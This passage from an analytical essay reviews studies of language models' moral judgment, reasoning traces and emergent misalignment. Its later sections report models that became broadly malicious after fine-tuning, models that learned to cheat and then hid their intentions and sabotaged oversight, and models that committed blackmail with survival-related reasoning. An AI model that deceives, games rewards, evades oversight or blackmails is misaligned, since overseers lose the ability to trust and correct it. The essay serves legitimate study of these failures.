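Chance would rarely produce this. If a model's five rates differed clearly but came in random order, they would steadily rise or fall in only 2 of the 120 possible orders. However, a model that ignores the stakes also scores 1, which accounts for some of the high scores. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large hardly changed their recommendations on the sales call as the price rose to half of somebody's pension. GPT-5.4 became less willing to recommend the upgrade through the fourth level, then more willing at the fifth, and it's hard to think of a moral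 view that would explain that.

A model can therefore respond sensibly, on average, to rising harm and still give opposite verdicts on two paraphrases of the same case. This may be because Libert and colleagues chose dilemmas in which both options are defensible.

### When the case is nearly balanced

Schwitzgebel and Cushman's philosophers were easily swayed on Switch, perhaps because it is nearly balanced, and the same could be true of models in these dilemmas. Suppose a judge acts with probability

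*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*f* + *w*))

where *f* is how strongly the facts favor acting and *w* is the push from the wording. If the facts are evenly balanced (*f* = 0), changing *w* from −1 to 1 raises the probability from 27% to 73%. If they clearly favor acting (*f* = 4), the same change raises it only from 95% to 99%. The wording has the same influence in both cases, but an invariance test would detect it easily only in the balanced one.

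Even a shift of 99 points doesn't prove that the wording outweighs the facts. Suppose a model always intervenes in the leak at or above a certain level of harm and never below it. That threshold is level 4 under two of the paraphrases and level 3 under the other three. At level 3 its intervention rates are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, a shift of 100 points, and its stability over all five levels is only 0.55. Yet the rewording moved the threshold by just one step of harm. The number of steps of harm a paraphrase can outweigh would be a more useful measure than the largest shift.

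Direct evidence supports this objection. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* also tested cases without a conflict of values, and the models were highly accurate on these however the researchers phrased the question. In Libert and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4 was unstable and indecisive on the privacy question, but it made the right choice every time once the added information settled the matter. A judge with a decent grasp of the facts and no firm view of the dilemma would behave the same way.

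The objection fits other models less well. Mistral, GLM and Llama were indecisive on the privacy question and still did poorly after the added information had settled it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a different mistake. It favored direct answers to customers so strongly that it sometimes kept giving details after the legal team had reported errors in the internal documents and the customer had asked for the link instead. It chose correctly in about 72% of the settled runs. These cases weren't balanced, so a small push from the wording can't explain the errors.

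The objection also explains instability better than it excuses it. An agent that finds a case evenly balanced could adopt a rule for such cases, such as waiting for a human, and then the wording wouldn't matter. Libert and colleagues count an agent that consistently waits as decisive. People often do something like this when they notice that a decision could go either way, and a company that lets an agent control a chemical plant would presumably want the agent to do the same.

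The experiment shows that irrelevant changes can determine what recent models do in hard cases, and that testing only one phrasing can give a badly misleading picture of a model. The researchers acknowledge that three dilemmas are too few to show that the models' verdicts are this fragile in general, and a model's score on one dilemma was a poor guide to its score on another. Newer versions have also replaced most of the nine models.

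### Facts buried among other facts

All these tests examine verdicts, but a model could also go wrong earlier, by failing to notice what matters. Kilov and colleagues tested whether models still notice what matters when the scenario isn't prepackaged.

In the first experiment, six models and 22 members of the public answered questions about 12 published moral vignettes. They had to list the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a judgment and say what else they would want to know. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs without knowing who or what had written them. No model did significantly worse than the human respondents on any question, and four of the six did better at identifying the relevant features.

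For the second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new stories without morally loaded language and surrounded the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. On these stories, three of the six models did significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had beaten people on the published vignettes, came last.

The paper calls this "a striking reversal", but the differences were modest. Its statistical model estimates that Claude's answers would beat the human ones 41% of the time on the new stories, and DeepSeek's about 47%. In the first experiment, the best model, GPT-4o, would have won 58% of the time. The models also did about as well as people at giving reasons and drawing conclusions from the features they had listed.

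The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because the researchers used the best of several human answers to each story but only the first answer from each model. The stories also contained distractions that the published vignettes lacked, and they were new, so the models couldn't have read them in training. Either difference could have caused the drop.

Professional philosophers did no better than the general public on any of the five questions, which makes the scores hard to interpret. The philosophers' answers may really have been no better. Or the raters, who weren't philosophers, may have been unable to recognize better answers, in which case we shouldn't rely too much on their ratings of the models.

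#### A thousand cases with distractions

Several of the same researchers have since run a larger test on newer models and reached a more favorable conclusion. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* used 1,000 short cases and eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models listed the morally relevant features of each case, first with the case alone and then with an emotional story, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat added as a distraction.

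To avoid relying on raters, the researchers used a program to convert each listed feature into a vector representing its meaning, then measured how similar the features were with and without the distraction. Answers about unrelated cases had an average similarity of about 0.61, while answers about the same case with and without a distraction averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the model. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what the features were about. A tiny model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, scored at or below the unrelated-case average under several of the distractions, so the method can detect failure.

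However, this method might miss the kind of failure that matters most, because it finds the closest match for each feature and averages the similarity scores. Suppose a model lists ten features of the donation story, and nine of them have matches in its other list with a similarity of 0.85. The tenth is the forged signature, which decides the case. The other list omits it, so its nearest match scores only 0.60. The average is still 0.825, well within the range that the researchers count as stable.

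The cases also used unusually explicit moral language. The researchers scored each one with a dictionary of moral words, required a high proportion of such words, and gave priority to the cases that scored highest. Kilov and colleagues had removed loaded language from their stories in the earlier study. The two results may therefore be compatible, because models may respond to moral features described in moral vocabulary but sometimes fail to respond to those that aren't. The newer models may also be better. Running them on the 12 older stories would help decide between these explanations.

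The researchers warn that stable lists are not enough either, because a model that gave the same generic list for every case would pass.

### Five guesses for one answer

Low scores can also come from misunderstanding the task. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) took arguments from encyclopedia articles on three ethical theories. They gave twelve models the premises and asked for the conclusion, or gave them the conclusion and asked for the premises. The models scored between 0.39 and 0.51 out of 1.

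Their measure, called F1, combines precision, the share of a model's claims that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct claims that it found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If an argument has one conclusion and the model lists five, including the right one, its recall is 1 but its precision is 0.2, so its score is 0.33. It would have scored 1 by giving only the right conclusion. The original instructions asked for every conclusion the premises supported, so the models lost points for doing roughly what they were told.

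The researchers then varied the instructions for five models. When the instructions included the number of premises in an argument, four of the models' scores on those questions rose from 0.46–0.52 to 0.60–0.68. A short explanation of what counts as an argument also helped most of them. With the best format and framing for each model, all five scored 0.65–0.68, but these scores are inflated because the researchers picked each model's best condition after seeing the results. Using the same improved instructions for every model raised the average from 0.51 to 0.58.

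Much, but not all, of the apparent weakness therefore came from the format. The remaining errors are hard to interpret because the grading model's grades agreed only moderately with a human grader's. Removing the encyclopedia text hardly hurt the scores and often improved them, which suggests that the models had already learned these arguments and that even a high score might reflect memory.

This objection applies most naturally to tests in which a model writes a list, such as those of Kilov and colleagues, because a model that lists too much may look as if it can't tell what matters. The objection is much weaker against the tests of Libert and colleagues, in which models only had to take an action or not, and the format stayed the same across paraphrases. It also doesn't explain why a model would change its choice when "Case 1" becomes "(A)", since the question is just as clear as before.

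### A policy with errors, or no policy

Libert and colleagues leave two explanations open. A model may have a stable policy, meaning a consistent way of getting from situations to verdicts, which the wording sometimes distorts. Or it may have no such policy, so the shifts in its verdicts aren't deviations from one. On the second explanation, next-token prediction inherently makes verdicts depend on the surface of the text.

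A language model learns everything about a case through text, including the facts, but it can still compute something that stays the same when the wording changes. Othello-GPT, for example, received only lists of moves and still kept track of the board. Experiments can test whether a given model does the same with the facts of a moral case.

The results are hard to explain if the models have no policy at all. Without one, they would be unlikely to respond consistently to rising stakes in 22 of 27 combinations, and GPT-5.4 would be unlikely to get every settled version of the privacy question right. But a single policy with random errors doesn't explain the results well either. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the leak and 0.21 on the privacy question, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept favoring openness when the facts no longer supported it.

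The partial-rules view is a third explanation, which Libert and colleagues don't discuss. A model may have several local policies that work well when one clearly applies, with the wording determining the verdict when they conflict or none applies. This seems the most likely of the three explanations, but it is also the most flexible, so these results were the least likely to contradict it.

The experiment's design could help separate the explanations because every paraphrase appears at every level of stakes. If the model applies one policy, greater harm should push the verdict in the same direction under every paraphrase, and rewording should only move the point at which the verdict changes. If it has no such policy, greater harm might make the model more likely to act under one paraphrase and less likely under another. The monotonicity score can't detect this reversal because it, too, averages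 over the paraphrases. Suppose there were two paraphrases, and the model's rate of acting rose steadily from 0 to 1 under one and fell steadily from 1 to 0 under the other. The average would be 0.5 at every level, and the model would get a perfect score.

The answer matters to developers because it affects whether they can get a stable verdict by rewording a question and taking the majority answer. Suppose a model has a policy, and each paraphrase independently has a one-in-five chance of reversing its verdict. The majority answer across five wordings would then match the policy's verdict 94% of the time. If the model had no policy, another five wordings could easily produce a different majority. Anyone can compare majorities from different sets of wordings without knowing which verdict is right, as long as the case isn't so balanced that even a good judge would waver. Consistent majorities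 wouldn't show that the policy is a good one, since a model that always obeys the engineer would produce them too.

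## Do the stated reasons produce the verdict?

An agent that always obeys the engineer could still explain its choices well, giving relevant reasons that have no effect on what it decides. It could write that the chemicals threaten a school when she asks it to stop the leak, and that the manager hasn't approved an intervention when she tells it to wait.

Suppose a model writes "She now believes something false about her money" and then condemns the brother. The sentence could have caused the verdict, because a language model's predictions depend on the text it has already written. The sentence and the verdict could also both come from an internal representation of the false belief, in which case the model would have condemned the brother even without writing the sentence. Or the sentence could be a rationalization, written to fit a verdict that something else had settled, such as the user's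 angry tone.

A reasoning trace comes before the answer and could have caused it, unlike a justification given afterward. Researchers can test whether it did by changing the trace. They can also change the fact in the story that the reason mentions.

| If the reason | Change the reason in the trace | Change the fact in the story |
|---|---|---|
| causes the verdict | verdict moves | verdict moves |
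| accompanies the verdict | verdict stays | verdict moves |
| rationalizes the verdict | verdict stays | verdict stays |

Real reasons may be mixtures of these. A reason that only accompanies a verdict can still accurately describe what mattered, so a model doesn't have to reason in writing to be morally competent. The problem is rationalization. Henselmans and colleagues cite experiments in which a planted bias affected models' answers but didn't appear in their written reasoning. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it had added two numbers by carrying the 1 was similarly unreliable.

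### Rewriting the trace

If researchers replaced a model's whole trace with an argument for the opposite action and the verdict changed, the result would be hard to interpret. The argument makes clear which verdict it favors, so a model that merely keeps its text consistent would give that verdict even if the reasons were bad.

A more informative test would change one fact in the trace and let the model generate the conclusion. In the donation story, for example, researchers could replace "the son signed the form" with "someone else signed the form".

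*Thought Branches* (2025) tested edits to individual sentences in models' reasoning traces, in scenarios where a model might commit blackmail or report wrongdoing. Sentences that the researchers wrote by hand or took from other traces had little effect. The models often ignored them or soon wrote something that overrode them. Decisions changed much more when the model generated a new version of one of its own sentences and continued from there. For some kinds of sentence, this reduced the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing by up to 100%. Testing only with handwritten or borrowed sentences can therefore make a trace seem irrelevant to the decision when it isn't.

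Sentences about the model's own survival were an exception. Changing them had little effect, whichever method the researchers used. A reader who saw such a sentence just before the model blackmailed someone would naturally take it for the motive.

A trace might also help only by giving the model more room to compute, as the swapped traces seemed to do in the mazes. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) controlled for this. Under pressure, OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1 tended to act against their own moral judgment. Asking them to think about what was at stake before acting brought their choices closer to that judgment than a non-moral task of the same length did, so the content of the thinking mattered.

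On OLMo-3, naming the relevant norm accounted for about a third of the effect. The model finished reasoning within the 512-token limit in only 8% of runs, so the researchers usually forced an answer partway through. When they raised the limit to 2,048 tokens, the decision stayed the same in 12 of 16 scenarios. Deliberation also made the wrong choice less common without pressure, so part of the effect may be general caution.

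### Thinking on and off

Researchers can also remove the reasoning trace. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* ran five models on 100 scenarios with reasoning mode off and on a light setting, collecting three answers per scenario in each setting. For Gemini, "off" meant minimal reasoning. The prompt asked for the verdict before the reasons, so when the mode was fully off, no written reasoning could have influenced the verdict. The models also had to name the ethical theory their answer relied on.

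| Model | Average reasoning (tokens) | Verdicts that changed | Theories that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

The models evidently didn't need to write out their reasoning to reach most of their verdicts. But many of the scenarios were classics such as the trolley problem, so the models may have remembered the usual answers. Claude also wrote so little that its result is almost no evidence about longer reasoning.

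Some of the changes must be due to chance. If a model calls an act permissible two-thirds of the time, the majority of its three answers will differ between two identical experiments 38% of the time. Under any one setting, a model's three answers disagreed on at most seven scenarios, and seven such scenarios would produce two or three changes by chance. Thinking therefore probably did change some of DeepSeek's and Qwen's verdicts, but the single changes for Claude and Gemini are no evidence of an effect.

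The study concludes that reasoning changes the theory label given as the rationale more often than it changes the verdict. But the labels were also less stable than the verdicts across identical calls, varying on 4 to 22 scenarios. The models chose from six labels but only two verdicts, so much of the difference could be noise.

A similar problem affects the finding that thinking brought the models closer together. On the 21 scenarios where they disagreed with thinking off, the average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10 with thinking on. If researchers select cases for their disagreement and retest them, agreement will tend to rise by chance. It will also tend to fall in cases that began with full agreement, and in four of the other 79 scenarios, one model did disagree with the others once thinking was on.

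Thinking also made three of the models more consistent when only details such as a person's race or occupation changed. Out of ten sets of cases, the number with inconsistent answers fell from three to one for DeepSeek and from two to one for both GPT-5.5 and Qwen. These are good signs, but the improvement across all three models totals only four sets.

### Reasoning in another language

Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, gave nine models 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese benchmark. They presented each dilemma in both English and Chinese, and told the model which of the two languages to reason in.

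In one story, wealthy parents won't support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents when it read and reasoned in English, but supported them when it did both in Chinese.

On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the reasoning language shifted the share of people a model condemned by an average of 7.2 percentage points, while changing the story's language shifted it by 3.5 points. The figures for the Chinese dilemmas were almost the same, 6.9 and 3.3. Most models were more lenient when both the story and the reasoning were in Chinese.

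Reasoning language mostly had a larger effect than the story's language on how harsh the models were overall, but these averages overstate its effect on individual verdicts. If 20 verdicts in 100 change, the share of condemnations moves by 20 points when they all change in the same direction, and not at all when they split evenly. In the Reddit dilemmas, changing the reasoning language reversed about as many verdicts as changing the story's language. In the Chinese dilemmas, changing the story's language reversed clearly more verdicts in four of the nine models.

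The experiment suggests that what a model writes before its answer affects the answer. But it is poor evidence that the model follows the reasons in its trace, since the case for or against demanding a paternity test is the same in English and Chinese. The result looks more like a failed invariance test. Li and colleagues point out that people who reason in a foreign language also judge somewhat differently, so this failure isn't unique to machines.

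It is also unclear which part of the change mattered. The prompt told the model to act as a native speaker, so it may have been playing a character. Chinese traces were about a quarter as long as English ones, and shorter traces tended to go with more lenient verdicts. Some models mostly did not follow the instruction to reason in English about a Chinese story.

Verdicts changed mainly when the written reasoning did. With the story's language held fixed, 19.3% of verdicts differed between the two reasoning languages. In the quarter of cases where the reasoning texts were most alike, only 2.9% differed. We would expect this if the reasoning caused the verdict, but also if a third factor, such as the character the model was playing, changed both.

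### Reasons before and after the verdict

For *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) wrote 640 cases in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. They had models explain their reasoning sometimes before deciding and sometimes after.

Another model sorted the reasons into 16 types. Eight were consequentialist, or about outcomes, such as the number of lives saved or what the survivors might contribute, and eight were deontological, or about duties, such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable.

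| Average over all models | Reasons first | Decision first |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons about outcomes | 52.6% | 61.5% |
| Reasons about duties | 47.4% | 38.5% |
| Preference for the larger group (0 to 1) | 0.79 | 0.64 |

The paper describes reasoning before a decision as favoring duties. That was true of choices between men and women, but the overall average was close to even. The clearer finding is that explanations written afterward contained more reasons about outcomes.

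Reasoning first also seems to have influenced the choice, since models that reasoned before deciding chose the larger group more often. Models that decided first saved fewer people, even though they gave more reasons about outcomes. This comparison is rough, because the figures for reasons include cases with groups of equal size. Still, the pattern would be unlikely if the models' explanations reported how they had decided.

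Samway and colleagues also found that the reasons a model gave before deciding predicted its choices better than the reasons it gave afterward. They suggest that the later reasons may serve to satisfy a reader who expects an explanation. But the correlations compare whole models, so they can't show that a given reason led to a given decision.

For one pair of models, the balance of stated reasons could not have predicted the large difference in their decisions. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.74 for preferring the larger group, and a version fine-tuned on DeepSeek R1's reasoning scored 0.99. In both versions, reasons about duties slightly outnumbered reasons about outcomes, by almost the same margin.

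### High-minded reasons

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg described six stages of moral development, from avoiding punishment, through following society's rules, to universal principles. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* applied his scheme to more than 600 answers from 13 models on six classic dilemmas. Judge models placed 86% of the answers in the top two stages, which only about 20% of people reach. They placed 10% of the answers at stage 4, where about half of people are. Even the smallest model, Ministral 8B, had an average stage of 5.17.

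The paper calls this "moral ventriloquism". It hypothesizes that post-training teaches models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that leads people to it. It also found that models stayed at nearly the same stage whatever the dilemma, and argues that a system that gives the same output for different problems isn't reasoning about them.

However, a consistent and mature reasoner would also score high on every dilemma. A philosopher could reason from principles about both stolen food and a broken promise without ignoring the differences between them. The models did respond to such differences, since nearly all of them broke the rule in the trolley, stolen-food and promise dilemmas, and nearly all followed it in the one about a doctor telling the truth. Only the stage of their reasoning stayed the same, and a six-point scale leaves out most of what an answer contains.

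It also isn't clear why a model would have to pass through the human stages. A model's moral competence depends on what affects its verdicts now, and it could have learned to respond to the right considerations by another route. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* also acknowledges that the top stages resemble what post-training rewards. The judges had received such training too, so they may have been scoring a style they share.

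The paper's better argument is based on moral decoupling, its term for a model giving high-stage reasons for a low-stage action. A mature reasoner, however consistent, wouldn't choose an action its own reasons don't support. The gap between reasons and action was largest for GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest for DeepSeek R1 and the thinking version of Qwen3-235B.

But the paper's way of measuring this weakens the argument. It treats breaking the rule as the principled choice, whereas Kohlberg classified people by their reasons, not their choices. A doctor who tells a patient the truth because the patient has a right to decide about treatment is following a rule for a principled reason, and that reason fits the action. To show decoupling, the judges would have to identify which action the stated reasons support and check whether the model chose it. Even by the paper's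 measure, reasons and actions were consistent for most models. Ventriloquism is still possible, but these results are weak evidence for it.

### Marking the reasoning

A person can reason at a high stage and still miss what matters in a particular case. *MOREBENCH* tests for this with 1,000 scenarios. Experts in moral philosophy, 53 in all, wrote at least 20 criteria per scenario for what good reasoning should include or avoid. For half of the scenarios, a judge model then checked whether the models' reasoning traces met the criteria.

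The paper reports that the traces met 77.5% of the criteria on avoiding harm but only 41.5% of those on logical reasoning, which covers how a model weighs considerations against each other. (Its detailed results for the 14 models average 81.1% and 47.9%.) Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lowest on logical reasoning, at 26.9%. In one scenario it missed that relying on an AI chess tutor could weaken students' independent thinking and so hurt their results in an upcoming tournament.

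This suggests that models are better at not giving bad advice than at working out what to do. The comparison favors avoiding harm, though, because a model can meet a criterion that forbids something by leaving it out, but must write something to show how it weighed two considerations. The standard is also high. Even the best expert-written arguments, at about 500 words each, averaged only 0.53 to 0.55 out of 1 on the benchmark's overall score, which works a little differently.

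A low mark also doesn't show that a model reasoned badly. In several model families, smaller models wrote better traces than larger ones, and the researchers suggest that larger models may do more of their reasoning internally. For the closed models, the researchers mostly had summaries of the traces, which may omit steps. A mark measures only what the model wrote, and a model could write an excellent analysis and then give a verdict that doesn't depend on it.

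### Cross-examining the models

Henselmans and colleagues questioned models about their reasons. They gave nine models 200 dilemmas with no clearly preferred action and let each model answer in its own words. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified the type of argument in each model's trace and in its justification. It used a list of argument types by the philosopher Douglas Walton and his colleagues, which pairs each type with critical questions that a defender of the argument should be able to answer.

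If a model argued that the brother should confess because honesty would restore his sister's trust, the judge might ask whether another action would restore it better, or whether confessing would sacrifice something more important. The model had to answer such questions separately for the trace and for the justification. Claude and GPT-5.4 scored each defense on whether its claims were acceptable, relevant, and sufficient to support the conclusion. The two judges agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defense had failed, and people decided the remaining cases.

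| Model | Defenses that failed on some criterion | Average quality (0 to 1) | Same type of argument in trace and justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0% | 0.89 | unknown |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 3.3% | 0.80 | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.3% | 0.79 | 78.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 7.5% | 0.80 | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3% | 0.75 | 79.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11.3% | 0.83 | 77.0% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 12.8% | 0.74 | 66.5% |
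| Llama 3.3 | 50.6% | 0.71 | 58.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8% | 0.79 | 62.5% |

18.2% of the defenses failed at least one criterion, and Claude and Llama accounted for about two-thirds of these failures. Llama often did not follow the required format, which made its reasoning hard to separate from its answer. Claude's defenses had the same average quality as DeepSeek's but failed far more often.

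The models' claims were almost always relevant. Their defenses failed when they didn't give enough reason for the conclusion. The failed defenses were about as long as the good ones but contained more words such as "might" and "perhaps". Only 2.1% of all scored defenses contradicted or abandoned the original argument. Usually the model just weakened its claim when challenged.

Conceding may be right in a dilemma with no clearly preferred action. The scoring can't distinguish an honest concession from evasion, so Claude's failure rate doesn't show that its moral reasoning was worse than GPT-5.4's.

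#### One argument for deciding, another for the reader

Each model whose traces the researchers could examine used one type of argument in its trace and another in its justification in at least a fifth of the dilemmas. They could not examine GPT-5.4's traces because OpenAI encrypts them. Arguments from consequences rose from about 8% in the traces to about 16% in the justifications, while arguments that an action serves some value fell from about 72% to 67%. Samway and colleagues found a similar shift toward consequences using a different method, so the shift is probably real.

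A single model assigned all the labels, so inconsistent labeling may explain some of the mismatches, though random errors wouldn't double the share of one type. A mismatch also needn't be a rationalization, since someone may decide for two reasons and state only the one that is easier to explain. Even so, an auditor who read only the justifications would overestimate how much these models reason from consequences.

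The models defended their traces slightly better than their polished justifications, with differences of at most 0.037 on any criterion, on a scale from 0 to 1. These differences may be due to the setup, since a model defending its trace was given both the trace and the justification, while a model defending its justification was given only the justification. Also, for Claude and Gemini, the "trace" was a summary supplied by the developer.

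#### Does a good defense refute the facsimile?

The researchers conclude that their results count against the strong facsimile hypothesis. That conclusion follows for these dilemmas, because the models' defenses didn't collapse under questioning.

A model may have learned to answer critical questions the same way it learned to write the argument, as the weak facsimile hypothesis allows, so it doesn't follow that the reasons produced the verdicts. Walton's questions are also standard, which makes them easier to learn to answer.

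The experiment didn't ask models to defend verdicts they had rejected, which would be a useful comparison. Researchers could give a model such a verdict, along with a justification for it, and ask for a defense. If the model defended the rejected verdict as well as its own, a good defense would be no evidence of how it reached a verdict. It might defend the rejected verdict less well. Henselmans and colleagues cite debate experiments in which models assigned an incorrect position were less persuasive and more likely to concede. Unlike these dilemmas, though, those debates had correct answers.

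### The same verdict for different motives

Models can also reach the same verdicts as people while interpreting the situation differently. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) used a story about a physician who learns of fraudulent billing and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Five models and two groups of people (125 and 742 participants) rated the physician's character and motives from 1 to 6.

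The models' average character ratings rose and fell with people's across the four versions of the story, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.95 for the first group. But four averages are too few for these correlations to mean much. Llama 3.1 8B's was 0.92 even though it rated the silent physician and the one who went to the newspaper almost identically. The effect of reporting the fraud at all is more informative.

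| Change in rating when the physician reports the fraud | People (first group) | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Good character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Acting from duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wanting to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Wanting to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People thought better of a physician who reported the fraud, but they also suspected more hostility and saw no greater wish to help. Every model attributed a greater wish to help to the physician who reported. In four of the five models, hostile motives were also less strongly associated with bad character than they were for people. The models seem to have approved of a physician with kinder motives than people assumed.

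Neither interpretation is clearly wrong, because the story left the motives open. The models rated motive and character in the same response, so the study can't show that one rating affected the other. Many ratings were also at or near the top of the scale, which can make a connection look weaker than it is.

A follow-up could state the physician's motive in the story. The physician would report the fraud to protect patients in one version and to ruin a rival in another, with everything else the same. If a model labeled the second motive hostile but rated both physicians equally favorably, it would have identified the motive, but the motive would not have affected its verdict. Some consequentialists would defend that, since the fraud stops either way, but most people would not.

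## Does trained ethical behavior carry over to new situations?

If a model ignores the physician's motive, its developers can train it to consider motives. They then have to find out what the model learned. The usual method is to train a model on one kind of conduct and test it on another.

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse to help forge consent forms. The model might learn a rule only about forms, and its other behavior would stay the same. If it learned a rule about deception, it would also stop helping a man mislead his sister about her money. It might even learn to write as a scrupulous person would, and become more polite and use more footnotes as well as being more honest. Only cases unlike the training examples can show which of these it learned.

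### Bad code and bad advice

The best-known result of this kind concerns bad conduct, and researchers found it by accident. In 2025, Jan Betley and his colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. On eight questions they had selected, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

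*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes their controls. Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for an educational purpose, such as a class on computer security. The second control is the more interesting one, because the answers contain the same kind of flaws but nobody gets hurt or misled. What the model learned from the code seems to have depended on a morally relevant fact about the request. (It might also have depended on harmless words such as "class", which the control doesn't rule out.)

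In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect outside programming. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any of the fields made the model broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on correct answers didn't. When a user who needed money quickly asked for ideas, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

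The training also caused broad misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, so the effect can't simply come from weakening learned refusals. Wang and colleagues also got broad misalignment in many cases without imitation, by using reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini for wrong answers without giving it any to copy. Because a reward is a single number and carries very little information, they suggest that the training draws on something the model already represents.

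Learning to cheat also seems to affect how models behave in other situations, though results differ on how much. When OpenAI researchers trained models to cheat on real coding tasks, the models became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Anthropic reported wider effects in November 2025 from a model that learned to cheat in coding environments used to develop Claude. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, that model began hiding its intentions and cooperating with malicious actors, which nobody had trained it to do.

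### The villain in the training data

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. This is a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs had 2.1 million. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning, then tested each by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature to the model's activations as it generates text.

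The "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In ordinary text, it responds most to toxic speech by morally dubious characters, and a model steered with it writes like a comic villain. Several other strong features respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

They propose that a model learns many kinds of character in its first stage of training. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, because this lowers the loss, and those characters' other traits become stronger too.

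A small calculation shows why this would also account for the control. Suppose a predictor thinks each programmer is either careful or malicious, and starts with a 1% probability of malicious. Malicious programmers put a security flaw in 80% of their answers, and careful ones do so in 2%. After one flawed answer, the probability that the programmer is malicious is

(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 0.29

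After two flawed answers, the probability that the programmer is malicious is 0.94. But if the user asked for flawed code to show a class, a careful programmer would be just as likely to supply it as a malicious one, so the probability stays at 0.01 no matter how many such answers the predictor is given. Fine-tuning adjusts weights and doesn't carry out this calculation, but it rewards the same inference, which also distinguishes strict authors from lenient ones.

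In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of persona features in four models with public weights. Steering previously well-behaved models with a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

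#### A principle or a character?

Such broad effects suggest that a network uses some of the same internal representation for insecure code, dangerous medical advice and criminal suggestions. If it kept a separate rule for each, we would not expect fine-tuning on 6,000 flawed programs to change its answers about money. The shared part could be a principle, such as not harming people who trust you, that the fine-tuning reversed, or it could be a stock character from fiction.

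The evidence favors the view that models learn a character rather than a principle about harm, since such a principle has no particular connection with sarcasm. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) discusses earlier work in which training on unpopular aesthetic preferences also caused emergent misalignment. An answer expressing a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, for example, breaks no moral principle, but it sounds like something a contrary or unpleasant character might say.

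The misaligned character also disappears quickly with further training. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to write insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training it instead on a similar amount of correct health advice lowered the rate to 0.5%. That model still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code, so its general character had recovered faster than its habit of writing insecure code.

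A model may still have moral principles. Recognizing a villain requires telling bad conduct from good, so a network that groups insecure code with bank robbery has learned something about what they have in common. It is unclear whether it could apply that to a kind of wrongdoing no fictional villain has tried.

### How far it spreads

Li and colleagues found that emergent misalignment weakens gradually as questions become less similar to the fine-tuning data, although the term suggests that the whole model turns bad at once. For each of 822 test questions, they measured the distance between the original model's internal representation of the question and its average representation of the fine-tuning questions. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the correlation between this distance and how malicious the fine-tuned model's answers were averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect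 inverse ranking. For the original models, it averaged −0.07.

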